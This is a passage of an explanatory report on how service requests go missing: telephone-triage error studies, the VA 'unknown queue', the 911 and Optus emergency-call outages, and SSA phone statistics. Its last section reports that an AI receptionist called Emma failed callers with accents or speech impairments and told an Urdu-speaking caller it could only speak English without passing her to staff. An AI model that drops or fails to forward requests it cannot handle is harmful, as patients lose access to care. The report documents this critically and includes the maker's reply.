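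These data do not include callers whom handlers never passed on, whose calls are the closest match to the requests an agent does not forward. About 15% of calls to NHS 111 end with advice on self-care. Sexton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 11% of patients given such advice went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Of those, 37% were admitted to hospital, which is about 4% of all patients given the advice.

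Hospital visits are only a stand-in for need, so other researchers have used diagnoses. Spek, Dobbe and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage*, followed 3,064 Dutch adults who had rung an out-of-hours service with chest discomfort or shortness of breath. According to their GPs' records, 316 of them had a life-threatening condition. Triage nurses had rated 102 of these 316 (32%) as able to wait more than an hour. They still rated about three-quarters of the 102 as needing to see a doctor within three hours, and only 16 as needing telephone advice alone. Most under-triaged callers were therefore still referred to a doctor, although a three-hour wait is dangerous with a heart attack.

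The nurses also rated about half of the callers without a life-threatening condition as urgent. Raising sensitivity further means rating even more of these callers as urgent. Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage of acute chest pain*, found that Dutch triage staff caught 35 of 36 major events among 280 callers with chest pain, a sensitivity of 97.2%. But they rated 82.5% of the callers as urgent, and specificity was only 19.7%. With so few events, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 86%.

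### Actors posing as patients

In test calls, researchers know what the caller needs because they wrote the case. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008), trained callers presented each of seven made-up cases three times to each of 17 centres, making 357 calls over a year. The centres had agreed that researchers might select them but did not know they had been chosen, and none recognised a test call.

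A panel of GPs had decided the correct outcome for each case. Call handlers reached it in 58% of calls, underestimated the urgency in 41% and overestimated it in 1%. They gave self-care advice 94% to 100% of the time in the four cases where it was correct. But in the three cases where the patient should have come in the same evening, they said so in only 17 of 153 calls (11%). Giving self-care advice on every call would have been correct 57% of the time, almost as often as the call handlers were.

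Six of the cases formed three pairs, and the cases in each pair differed in a single answer. For example, two callers each had a five-year-old who had vomited three times, but one of the children had also fallen and hit his head that afternoon. That child's caller mentioned the fall only if the call handler asked about head injuries. On average, call handlers asked 21% of the questions the panel considered obligatory, so they rarely learned the fact that distinguished one case from the other.

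Asking the right questions did not guarantee the right advice either. One call handler learned that a caller with a nosebleed also had several bruises and correctly said that there might be something wrong with the caller's blood, but advised seeing a doctor the following week. The centre whose staff asked the largest share of the obligatory questions (42%) reached the right outcome in only 52% of calls. An AI agent can easily ask every question on a list, but it also has to recognize which answer changes the decision.

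Derkx and colleagues deliberately hid the decisive fact and left out cases that needed immediate care, which earlier research suggests call handlers deal with well. The 11% is therefore not an estimate of how often Dutch centres recognize urgent calls in general. *Development and testing of the KERNset* (Smits, Keizer and colleagues, 2017) summarizes earlier Dutch and international work and puts potentially unsafe decisions at about 10% of all telephone triage contacts, but about 50% in studies with high-risk simulated patients.

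Mellor, Sheppard and colleagues (2015), in *Receptionist rECognition and rEferral of Patients with Stroke (RECEPTS)*, tested GP receptionists, whose work an AI receptionist takes over. Role players made 520 calls to 52 English GP practices, describing a stroke each time. In 69% of the calls, the receptionist either told them to ring for an ambulance or put them through to a GP immediately. The study did not measure needless alarms, because every case was a stroke and a receptionist who sent every caller to hospital would have scored 100%.

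### Which callers people miss

Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, looked for the worst failures on Copenhagen's medical hotline, which is staffed by nurses and physicians. They searched for callers who received no home visit or hospital appointment, called an ambulance within two hours and were then admitted to hospital. After exclusions, they found 327 such calls, 0.04% of the 937,056 calls that year. They then analyzed recordings of 31 calls about 19 of the patients.

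Several of the patients had serious conditions that didn't sound like the textbook description. An elderly woman with severe abdominal pain compared it to kidney stones and could be heard struggling to breathe. The call handler said she probably had a stomach infection and told her to take two paracetamol and rest. When she later rang for an ambulance, the dispatcher treated the call as chest pain. In another case, a man was recorded calling the hotline three times about his 75-year-old wife's abdominal pain. She was having a heart attack, but his two further calls did not help.

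Some callers played down their own symptoms. A man with severe stomach pain suggested he might just be constipated or have eaten too much, and later went into hospital with a gallstone. Others gave long and confusing accounts, were drunk, or were speaking for a patient who was not with them. An old brain injury had impaired one woman's speech, which made it hard for the call handler to get her medical history. In some calls the handler was the problem. When one caller mentioned a temperature, the handler said that if they rang back in ten minutes to report 40°C, "then I won't believe you".

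These are plausible reasons for under-triage, but Gamst-Jensen and colleagues did not analyze a matching set of calls that went well. Many people with gallstones presumably play down their pain and still get an appointment. Call handlers communicated acceptably in 21 of the 31 calls, so politeness and good structure are not enough to prevent such misses. An AI agent will probably not get irritated with a caller, but it may be just as quick to accept "I've eaten too much" as an explanation.

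The English stroke calls are a cleaner test of how much wording matters. When a caller with vomiting, dizziness and double vision said "I think I'm having a stroke", receptionists sent the caller for immediate care in 48 of 52 calls. When a caller had similar symptoms but did not say "stroke", the odds of immediate care were about a thirtieth of those for a caller with a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech. In a questionnaire, 73% of receptionists could name all three of those signs, but only 2% knew that vomiting could be a sign of stroke.

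Inokuchi, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Factors associated with undertriage*, studied a Tokyo service that sends doctors to callers' homes. The visiting doctors decided that 1.3% of the patients needed an ambulance, although the telephone nurse had not thought so. The odds of this were about 15 times as high for patients over 75 as for children, and about twice as high for people with dementia as for those without it. Some of the difference with age may be because old people deteriorate quickly, rather than because they or their carers described the problem poorly.

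### Why the error rates differ so much

These studies put the rate of error anywhere from 0.04% to 89%. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as an error and what they divided it by:

| Calls | What counted as a miss | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen hotline | No visit offered, then an ambulance within two hours and admission | All calls | 0.04% |
| Tokyo home visits | Visiting doctor found that the patient needed an ambulance | Patients visited | 1.3% |
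| English clinicians | Rated able to wait over six hours, then admission or very urgent care | All calls they assessed | 1.7% |
| English clinicians | Rated able to wait over six hours | Patients admitted | 18.6% |
| Dutch nurses | Rated able to wait over an hour | Callers with a life-threatening condition | 32% |
| Dutch test calls | Not told to come in that evening | Test callers who should have come in | 89% |

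The Copenhagen figure is so low mainly because the definition is so strict. It leaves out anyone who waited three hours before ringing for an ambulance, whose own GP sent them to hospital, or who died at home. It also excludes psychiatric complaints, so the figure doesn't cover callers who were thinking of suicide. Matching calls to hospital records finds more cases, but it misses patients whose pain went untreated for a week and who never went to hospital. Most of the people in Denver who had stayed in pain would not have appeared in such data.

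Expert reviewers can spot those cases, but the result depends on who reviews the calls. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, asked 24 physicians to rate 1,294 recorded Danish calls. The physicians judged that nurses using decision-support software had under-triaged 3.7% of calls to a clinically relevant degree, compared with 7.3% for GPs without it. They also tended to be more lenient towards their own profession, even though students had masked the recordings to hide who was speaking.

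In *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage* (Schmitz-Grosz, Sommer-Meyer and colleagues, 2025), hospital staff assessed 556 children who arrived after a call to a Swiss children's helpline, and judged that the helpline had under-triaged 8.1% of them. A panel of telemedicine specialists then listened to the recordings and lowered the figure to 3.8%. But the panel reviewed only the cases that hospital staff thought the helpline had triaged wrongly, so it could only lower the error rate. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs the helpline.

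Test calls have neither problem, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to script. A careful evaluation of a phone service would use at least two of these methods, since one often detects calls that another misses.

### Human error as a standard for AI

The Dutch nurses missed 32% of life-threatening conditions, but those 102 misses were only 3.3% of the calls in the study. If a company reports that its agent under-triages 2% of calls, the closer comparison is with the 3.3%. A fair comparison would use the same mix of calls and the same definition of a miss for people and the agent, with reviewers who don't know which of them handled each call. It should divide the misses by the number of callers who needed a human. It should also report needless forwards, because an agent could look safer than a nurse simply by forwarding nearly everyone.

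An AI agent should be compared with the people it replaces. At a GP surgery those are usually receptionists, who in the English test failed to get immediate help for 31% of stroke callers. An agent that failed 20% of the same callers, with no more false alarms, would still make serious mistakes, but it would be an improvement. Hildebrandt and colleagues compared their own practice's results with the standard in some other industries, which is at most about four errors per million. None of the human services studied here comes close to that, and requiring it only of AI agents would sometimes keep a worse human service in place.

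But an agent that only matches the average person on the phone could still make the whole service less safe, because human services often include a later check. English clinicians raised the urgency of about 12% of the calls they reassessed, and the Denver practice received its faxes. Such checks may partly explain why the reviews summarized in *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare* (2026) found no apparent rise in deaths or hospital admissions from well-run nurse triage, although most of that evidence is observational. If a company replaces both the call handler and the later check with one agent, it needs to compare the agent with both together.

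Different people also make different mistakes. The sixteenfold gap between English clinicians is alarming, but a patient who rings back will often reach a different one. If a single agent takes every call, there is no such gap, but ringing back no longer helps. A standard for AI agents therefore has to set a minimum for each important kind of request and caller, as well as an average.

Little is known about how often human receptionists lose requests from people with strong accents or impaired speech. Graversen and colleagues excluded recordings with poor sound and those in which language problems had made triage difficult, and test callers are trained to speak clearly. A practice that wants to know whether an agent treats these patients worse than its staff did has to measure its staff before the agent takes over the phones, for instance with seeded test requests or by checking what happened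 to callers afterwards.

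## Investigations of lost orders, messages and emergency calls

The telephone triage studies mainly test whether the person answering recognizes that a caller needs help. Some of the most detailed evidence on the later steps (sending the request, delivering it and getting someone to act on it) comes from inspectors, coroners and regulators who reconstructed particular failures. Those failures involved conventional software and human staff, but an AI agent sends its requests through the same kinds of queues, inboxes and networks.

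### The unknown queue at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

On October 24, 2020, a hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to switch to a new records system from Cerner, a company Oracle later bought. Doctors used it to order scans, tests and follow-up appointments. By June 2021, the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, according to *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General.

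To place an order, a doctor had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The software could deliver the order only if Cerner had already matched that type of order to that location, but the list also included locations without a match. If the doctor picked one of those, the system accepted the doctor's signature, showed the order as successfully entered and moved it to a holding list called the unknown queue. The clinic that should have booked the patient never received the order. Hospital staff did not know about the queue and had no access to it. The department's old system had alerted doctors to invalid orders and blocked them from signing.

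Some patients revealed the problem when they asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician filed a trouble ticket, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. The orders dated from the changeover, when staff had to copy radiology orders from the old system by hand.

Orders kept going into the queue after it was discovered. Cerner did not remove the unmatched locations from the menu until September 2021, and it added a warning for doctors in February 2022. Until March 2022, the department could not itself list the orders in the queue, so a Cerner employee sent the hospital a daily report, and staff cancelled and reentered each order.

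The department's clinicians assessed 1,286 cases and identified 149 adverse events, of which 2 involved major harm, 52 moderate harm and 95 minor harm. In one of the two major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless veteran who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody booked the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran rang a crisis line with a plan to use a razor, and was later admitted to a psychiatric unit. In one of the minor cases, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment with a clinical pharmacist. By then a doctor had diagnosed chronic kidney disease, although the delay may not have caused it.

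The 149 events amount to about 12% of the assessments. This percentage can't be applied to all 11,000 orders, because VA OIG does not explain how the reviewers chose the 1,286 they assessed, and the inspectors did not independently verify the department's data. Reviewing those 1,286 orders for harm and then acting on them took roughly 1,050 staff hours, or about 49 minutes per order.

### The department's objections

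The department agreed to the inspectors' two recommendations but disputed much of the report. Donald Remy, the deputy secretary, argued that the queue was a failsafe that caught the undeliverable orders any large system produces, so that staff could correct them. He blamed the backlog on a shared failure of process, since staff had not managed the queue and Cerner had not reminded them to. Once hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest knew how to use the queue, they emphatically opposed abolishing it.

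The inspectors replied that there were options besides abolishing the queue or keeping it. Remy has a point, because Cerner's other customers have the same queue and work through it, and an undeliverable order is safer in a list that somebody checks than in no list. But nobody in Spokane was checking the queue, and a department official had compared the result to leaving "undeliverable mail behind a bush", a comparison Remy called inflammatory.

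The two sides also disagreed about whether the department should have known about the queue. Remy cited minutes from January 2020 and a workshop later that year. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given the department any information it could act on before the launch, and the official who had supposedly approved the queue said they had never heard of it. Cerner's customers had been describing problems with the queue on a user forum since 2014.

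Remy wrote that the main reason for unfilled orders was human error, such as data entry mistakes. That is true in the narrow sense that a doctor chose the wrong location, but the menu listed that location and the software accepted the order, so the doctor had no way to discover the mistake.

He also wanted to exclude the 8,531 radiology orders, about 77% of the total, arguing that they were for walk-in patients and had not really gone unfilled. The inspectors kept them in the count because radiology staff had to deal with each one. Even without them, 2,512 orders went missing.

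Finally, Remy asked for a comparison with the old system. The inspectors refused because the old system would not have accepted an invalid order. That is a good answer about this fault, but patients could also wait too long under the old system. One veteran asked for new compression socks in late September 2020, and nobody had scheduled the fitting when the new system started a month later. Staff reentered the order in December, and it went to the unknown queue. The following May, the veteran came to urgent care with worse swelling. A comparison would have helped separate the new delays from the old ones.

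On June 23, 2022, the head of the office running the project told the inspectors that work on the queue was complete and that it held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had counted 522 that morning. Remy's memo explains much of the gap. The 28 was the May average for Spokane alone, down from 1,221 in December 2020, and on the day of the meeting Spokane had only 5 orders in the queue. The inspectors had counted orders at six medical centers. If all these figures are right, Spokane had largely learned to manage the queue, and nearly all the remaining orders were at other hospitals. Neither side gave the age of the orders, which matters more than their number because an order can do more harm the longer it waits.

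In September 2022, VA OIG closed its recommendation to review why Cerner had not told the department about the queue, and recorded it as not implemented. In February 2023, it closed its recommendation to evaluate the queue and the fixes, and recorded that one as implemented.

### Messages to English GP practices

On November 14, 2023, Allan Hamilton emailed his GP practice in England that he was having difficulty breathing and asked for advice. Three days later, the practice emailed to ask whether he still needed an appointment. On November 19, he was found unresponsive at home, and a post-mortem showed that he had died of pneumonia. The coroner concluded in *Allan Hamilton* (Mutch, 2024) that he would probably not have died when he did if he had seen a doctor on the day he wrote.

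The practice encouraged patients to contact it electronically but had no system for tracking emailed queries and no clear process for triaging them. The case comes close to a silent drop because for three days nothing alerted staff to the urgent message in their inbox, although the email arrived without a technical fault and someone eventually answered it.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, looked at the online forms that have replaced many such emails and calls. More than 95% of GP practices had an online consultation tool in 2022. HSSIB's *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* describes a patient with a history of skin cancer who used one to report a new skin problem. A GP rang back and made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate for the type of cancer the patient seemed to have. While waiting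 for the appointment, the patient sent a second request because the problem was getting worse, but did not mention the earlier cancer. Administrative staff marked the request as routine because they assumed a specialist was already following the patient. Two weeks later a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient later needed complex surgery.

The second request reached the practice promptly, but the existing referral made it look less urgent. An agent with access to the patient's record could make the same mistake if it treats an open referral as proof that somebody is dealing with the problem, while an agent without access would miss the history of cancer.

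At some practices, HSSIB also found that administrators copied requests by hand from the online tool into the records system, and its investigators saw several that had ended up in the wrong patient's notes. Such a mistake is hard to notice, because the tool shows that the request came in and the records show that someone filed it.

Other patients never sent a request. Some found the forms too hard to use, and some wrongly believed their practice no longer accepted phone calls or visits. A few said they knew people who had not sought help for potentially serious conditions.

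### The 911 outage of April 2014

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on April 9, 2014, a routing facility in Englewood, Colorado, stopped connecting emergency calls to 81 local 911 call centers in seven US states. The failure lasted up to six hours and put more than 11 million people at risk of not getting through. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, reconstructed the failure in *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014). More than 6,600 calls never reached a call center, though nobody appears to have died as a result.

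Intrado, which ran the facility, used software that numbered each call sent to a call center over an older type of phone line. Its programmers had set a maximum, which IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying* puts at 40 million. When the counter reached it, the software stopped assigning lines, later calls timed out, and callers heard a busy signal.

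Intrado had a second facility in Miami that could have taken over at once, but the switch depended on the system detecting a serious fault. The first alarms came an hour after the failure, and a default setting labelled them "low level". The equipment grouped several thousand of these alarms into a summary, which did not attract the staff's attention. Engineers then spent hours working on the mistaken assumption that a separate 911 outage in Oregon was connected to this one. When they sent the calls through Miami, service came back almost immediately.

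None of the alarms measured how many calls were getting through. Afterwards, Intrado added one that compares successful calls with total calls in a 15-minute period, so it goes off whatever the cause of the failure.

Call centers in Washington State were among the first to notice the failure. They told their phone company, CenturyLink, which says it contacted Intrado at 12:58 a.m., about an hour after it began. Intrado did not understand the scale of the problem until around 2 a.m. Some call centers that phoned CenturyLink for information spent half an hour on hold.

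TCS, a company that supplied routing instructions for 911 calls from Comcast's internet phone customers, found the problem through its own records. Normally, the call center that received a call would ask TCS for the caller's location. That night, TCS received far fewer location queries than it had sent routing instructions, which set off an alarm. TCS told Comcast, and the two companies rerouted the calls to a backup center.

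In Northern California, none of the affected call centers noticed the outage. They had lost only calls from customers of two mobile networks, and other calls kept arriving. Officials there learned of the outage four months later, in August, when FCC staff interviewed them for the investigation. If the outage had affected only their area, they might never have found out.

The FCC concluded that basic safeguards would have prevented the outage. It said CenturyLink had agreed to pay a $16 million fine and Intrado $1.4 million.

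### The Optus outage of September 2025

On September 18, 2025, many customers of Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, could not reach Triple Zero, the national emergency number. The outage lasted almost 14 hours and affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* reports that the outage has been linked to two deaths.

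Optus's board commissioned an independent review by Kerry Schott, a former director of the state-owned broadband company NBN, which TelSoc's *News and Events* describes in detail. Optus's contractor, Nokia, was upgrading a firewall in South Australia. In the six previous such upgrades, engineers had left the equipment connected, but this time an Optus engineer decided to isolate it as a precaution. That is safe only if someone diverts the traffic first. Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include this step, and three reviewers missed the omission. After a brief failure, ordinary calls went through on another path, but most emergency calls did not.

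Of 605 attempts to call Triple Zero, 150 connected. (Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* gives 105, but 150 fits better with Information Age's figure of more than 450 failed calls.) A phone that can't reach its own network should place an emergency call through a competitor's, yet only 66 calls connected this way. According to the review, a suspected cause is a timer that controlled how long a phone kept trying before it looked for another route. Optus had cut the timer from 600 seconds to 10 to fix a different problem, in which some Google phones could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call.

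An alert went off within minutes of the work starting, but Nokia dismissed it as a side effect of the upgrade. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus opened an incident and asked whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the network after the change also didn't notice that call failures were rising.

According to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*, Optus's chief executive said two days after the outage that the company's data had shown nothing abnormal and that it did not specifically monitor emergency calls. The review found that Optus did monitor them, but only as a national total. A regional failure can be hard to detect in a national total. For example, if a region makes 5% of a country's emergency calls and 98% of calls normally connect, the failure of every call from that region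 lowers the national rate only to about 93%, which may look like ordinary variation on a day with few calls.

Telstra, which runs the service that answers Triple Zero calls, could not see the problem either. It reported no evidence of missed or failed calls in its systems, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The systems were working as intended, but the missing calls never reached them.

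Over about four hours, beginning at 10:13 a.m., five customers told Optus's call center that they could not reach Triple Zero. The operators checked whether each caller was in immediate danger and then looked for a fault in the phone or the nearby network. One customer asked for advice on buying a new handset. All five had described the problem correctly, but none of the operators passed it on.

Optus began testing emergency calls only after a warning from the South Australian ambulance service. TelSoc puts the warning at 1:31 p.m., while Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* puts it at 1:15 p.m. At 2:20 p.m., Optus told Nokia to undo the change, and service returned within minutes.

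Finding the people whose calls had failed took much longer. Optus knew of about 100 sometime after 8 p.m. and learned only around midnight that there were more than 600. It used the wrong email address when it notified the federal communications department, and it suggested in a follow-up that the outage may have affected only 10 calls, according to SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*.

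The Schott review lists ten mistakes and attributes them to a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, criticises the review for not examining why the engineers' decisions made sense to them at the time. They carried out the procedure that Nokia had selected and reviewers had approved, and they isolated the firewall to reduce risk. Engineers also see many ambiguous alerts, so it would help to know how often a harmless upgrade triggers one.

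This objection matters for preventing a repeat, because if nearly all alerts during upgrades are false, telling engineers to be more careful will probably achieve little. But dismissing the alerts still seems to have been a mistake, judged by the threshold for forwarding requests. Even if only one alert in 200 points to a real fault, a test call takes a minute or two, and hours of failed emergency calls do far more than 200 times as much harm as losing that time.

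In July 2026, Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, took Optus to court. It alleges 1,005 breaches of the company's duties to carry emergency calls, each with a maximum penalty of $250,000 (ACMA, 2026).

### What recurs across the failures

The VA queue and the two emergency outages came to light in similar ways, though at very different speeds:

| Failure | First warning from the software | Who raised it | Time to first report | Time to a fix |
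|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA unknown queue | None to the doctor or clinic | Patients, through a radiology technician | 4 days | About 11 months to correct the menu |
| 911 outage | Minor alarms after an hour | Call centers in Washington State | About 1 hour | About 6 hours |
| Optus outage | An alert within minutes | Customers | About 10 hours | About 14 hours |

The software produced warnings in both phone outages. Under a strict definition, the calls that failed after the first alert were not silent drops, because people who could have corrected the fault had some notice of it. In practice, a warning helps little if staff take it for noise. Intrado already had thousands of alarms, so more of the same kind would probably not have helped.

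The first people to notice a problem often had a specific reason to expect something. Patients were waiting for scans, and TCS knew that each routing instruction should lead to a location query. The Californian call centers had no reason to expect any particular call.

Warnings about the failures also got lost. Optus's operators did not pass on what the five customers told them. During the 911 outage, CenturyLink emailed call centers across Washington State, but officials in one county said many of the addresses were wrong. In December 2021, VA staff sent the head of the records project details of harm from the unknown queue. The following April, that official told Congress there was no evidence that the system had harmed any patients. A practice that relies on patients to report an agent's mistakes therefore has to check where those reports go, especially if the same agent answers the complaints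 line.

Several safeguards also contributed to the failures. The unknown queue existed to catch undeliverable orders, an engineer isolated the Optus firewall out of caution, and Optus had shortened its timer to help people reconnect.

### Failures that nobody investigates

An investigation happens only if someone notices a failure and considers it serious enough to pursue. Hamilton's case reached a coroner because he died. If he had recovered, the same three-day wait would probably have left no public record. The coroner's report also does not include the number of other emails the practice answered late, so the rate of late replies cannot be calculated from it.

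HSSIB found few reports of serious incidents involving online consultation tools, and researchers have described safety incidents in remote GP care as extremely rare. Yet staff at the practices HSSIB visited gave examples of harm or potential harm, and acknowledged that they had not always reported them. The reports alone therefore don't show how many incidents occurred, since ten reports could represent half of 20 incidents or 1% of 1,000. GPs also told the investigators that they are cautious with online requests, so actual harm may be fairly uncommon too.

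Software that gives triage advice can make incidents harder to trace. Several of the tools HSSIB saw used AI to give this advice, and staff had a mixed understanding of what the AI did and how accurate it was. If a receptionist follows bad advice from such a tool, the incident report may record only the receptionist's decision.

None of these investigations concerns an AI agent that closed or misrouted requests. Their lessons about queues, inboxes and alarms apply to agents fairly directly, but an agent's mistakes in judgment are likely to look different. Intrado's full counter blocked thousands of calls in one night, which made the fault visible. An agent that wrongly closes one request in 200 might lose one patient's message every few days at each of many practices. No practice would see a cluster, although the company running the agent might find one if it compared transcripts from all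 of them.

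## What automated phone lines count and what they leave out

Phone statistics cover every call, including those nobody complained about, whereas investigators study failures that somebody noticed. The statistics could in principle reveal lost requests that are too rare for any single practice to spot, but this depends on how the organization classifies calls that end without the caller reaching a person.

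The national phone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, shows how much these classifications matter. In mid-2025, the agency stopped publishing some of its figures, including how long people waited for a callback. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the agency's watchdog, the SSA Office of the Inspector General, for an audit. The office published it that December as *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

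### Where 94 million calls went

The line received about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025:

| How the call ended | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled it | 33 million | 35% |
| The agency classed it as abandoned | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% |

The agency counts the first two rows as callers served, for a total of 68 million, 65% more than the year before. The auditors put the number of calls that ended without service at about 25 million. That includes calls that got a busy message or were abandoned in the queue, but apparently not those where people hung up on the automated system.

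Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month this year, up from about 300,000 a month the year before. A new phone platform let callers check a claim or order a replacement Medicare card without speaking to an employee, and its chatbot could answer 74 frequently asked questions.

This growth exceeds the total increase in callers served. A 65% rise to 68 million implies about 41 million the year before. Automation handled about 3.6 million of those, so employees handled about 37.5 million, compared with 33 million in the later year. The number of calls that reached a person therefore apparently fell by more than 4 million, while the number "served" rose by 27 million. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures come from an older phone system and the auditors did not check them for this report. Until April 2025, the agency also counted automated responses instead of calls, so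 a caller who asked about a replacement card and then about an office address was counted twice.

### How the counting rules can hide a drop

The agency counts a call as served by automation if the caller got a response or completed a task and did not go on to an employee, whether or not the response helped. Someone who calls to ask why a payment stopped, hears a standard answer about payment dates and hangs up would count as served. The agency counts a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller neither gave a response nor completed a task. There were 3.8 million such calls from May to September. A caller who answers one question and then gives up seems to be left out of that figure.

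The callback rule comes closest to producing silent drops by design. When the expected wait exceeds five minutes, the system offers to call the caller back. If staff have not made the call by the end of the day, the agency cancels it instead of moving it to the next day's queue. The caller has done everything the system asked and may still be waiting for the call, but the request is no longer on the staff's list.

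The agency's statistics include cancelled callbacks under abandoned calls, along with people who hung up on hold and people who missed three attempts to ring them back. A manager can't tell from the total whether callers lost patience or the agency deleted their requests. The auditors do not report how many callbacks the agency cancelled.

Callbacks also lower the published waiting time, which the agency calls the average speed of answer. A caller who accepts a callback when the system first offers one counts as having waited zero minutes. According to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, people who stayed on hold until an employee answered waited 59 minutes on average. There were 9.3 million of them, and 23.8 million others got a callback. Counting every callback as zero gives

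(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 ≈ 17 minutes,

which is close to the official average of 15.9. Replacing the zero with the actual average wait for a callback, about 109 minutes, gives 95 minutes. Waiting for a callback is easier than listening to hold music, so 95 minutes overstates the inconvenience. But it is a better estimate of how long a request went without a human. Neither average includes callers who gave up, and in March 2025 the people who abandoned the queue had waited 38 minutes on average before they did.

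Callers who get a busy message at least know that they haven't got through and should ring later. In March, the busy rate reached 29.4%. The totals count calls, not people, so they don't show how many of these callers tried again. Counting calls can make the service look worse as well as better. For example, someone who gets through on the fifth attempt adds four calls to the 25 million without service, even though the request did reach a human.

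The agency measures satisfaction with a survey after the call, in which 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Only callers who spoke to an employee can take the survey, so it excludes everyone who never got through and the 35 million calls that automation handled, just over half of all calls served. People who dealt only with the automated system can comment on the agency's website, but someone who phones because they don't use the internet is unlikely to. The agency says it also routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls. That could reveal requests that needed a person, but the SSA Office of the Inspector General does not report how many transcripts staff read or what they found.

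### Why the figures could be accurate and the service better

The auditors concluded that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. They recalculated the monthly figures from the phone platform's data and got the same results. The figures were accurate in the sense that the agency had applied its own definitions correctly, but they count the calls that automation handled, whether or not it solved the caller's problem.

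The improvement also shows up in the less flattering measures:

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
| Wait for callers who stayed on hold | 51 min | 100 min | 19 min |
| Wait for a callback | 109 min | 152 min | 62 min |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

Abandoned calls also fell relative to the number of calls the agency served, from about one for every two in January to about one for every six in September. The decline is real, but every row of the table covers people who were trying to reach an employee, so the table cannot show whether the automated answers got better or worse.

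Some unmet need may also have moved from the phone line to the agency's local offices. In July, the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees a day from those offices to the phone line, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes in a month. Managers said they had seen no major problems at the local offices, but the auditors did not examine whether visitors there waited longer.

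Frank Bisignano, who runs the agency, welcomed the audit as proof of progress, while Warren accused him of lying about waiting times. Nextgov reports that Bisignano and the agency had used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably. That was misleading, since the wait time in June was 64.5 minutes, almost five times the average speed of answer of 13.3 minutes. Bisignano said figures were removed because publishing long waits discourages people from calling. That may be true, but callers who need to speak to a person also benefit from knowing to set aside an hour.

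### What containment can and cannot measure

Like the agency's count of calls served by automation, containment, the share of calls that end inside the automated system, includes callers who give up. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 calls, of which 700 end with the agent. At the first clinic, the agent resolves 650 of the 700 and 50 callers give up. At the second, it resolves 400 and 300 give up. Both clinics report containment of 70%. If the second clinic then makes it harder to reach a person and another 100 callers hang up, its containment rises to 80%.

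Containment is understandably popular. It is easy to calculate, and it rises when an agent gets better at answering simple questions. A low figure is fairly informative, since it means that staff still handle most calls. But a high figure is harder to interpret, because a caller who asks about opening hours, hears the answer and hangs up leaves much the same record as one who hangs up in despair.

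To estimate how often the agent closed a call without meeting the caller's request, operators can check whether the caller rang again within a few days or asked for a person before hanging up. These signs are imperfect, since a second call may concern something else and a patient who has moved to another practice won't ring again. A better estimate requires someone to read transcripts from a sample of the closed calls.

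If 10% of the calls that the SSA's automation handled failed to give callers what they needed, that would be about 3.5 million calls, more than the number that got a busy message. The published figures don't show whether the true share is 1% or 30%.

### Callers whom Emma could not understand

The stroke survivor in South Yorkshire tried several times to book through Emma before she changed practice, and her old surgery may well have counted each attempt as an answered call in its phone figures. Healthwatch Rotherham, the patient watchdog in a district next to Doncaster, found that Emma "does not respond well to variations in speech", including regional accents and speech impediments, according to The Next Web. An NHS standard has required practices to identify and meet patients' communication needs since 2016, so surgeries should already have planned for patients who speak in an unusual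 way.

Callers who don't speak English can also fail to get through. In Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did August 2026* (2026), a man said that his wife, who speaks Urdu and not English, had rung their GP. Emma told her that it was available only in English, and she could not reach a receptionist. When he tried it himself, Emma acknowledged that he spoke Urdu and found English difficult, but said it could currently speak only English. If his account is right, the agent had identified a caller it could not serve, which should have been enough reason to transfer the call.

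QuantumLoopAI, which makes Emma, describes it differently. In a reply that Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) quotes at length, the company says that Emma supports 17 languages besides English and transfers a call to reception when it cannot understand or deal with a request. The company adds that "anyone can ask to speak to a member of staff at any time" and that Emma makes no clinical decisions.

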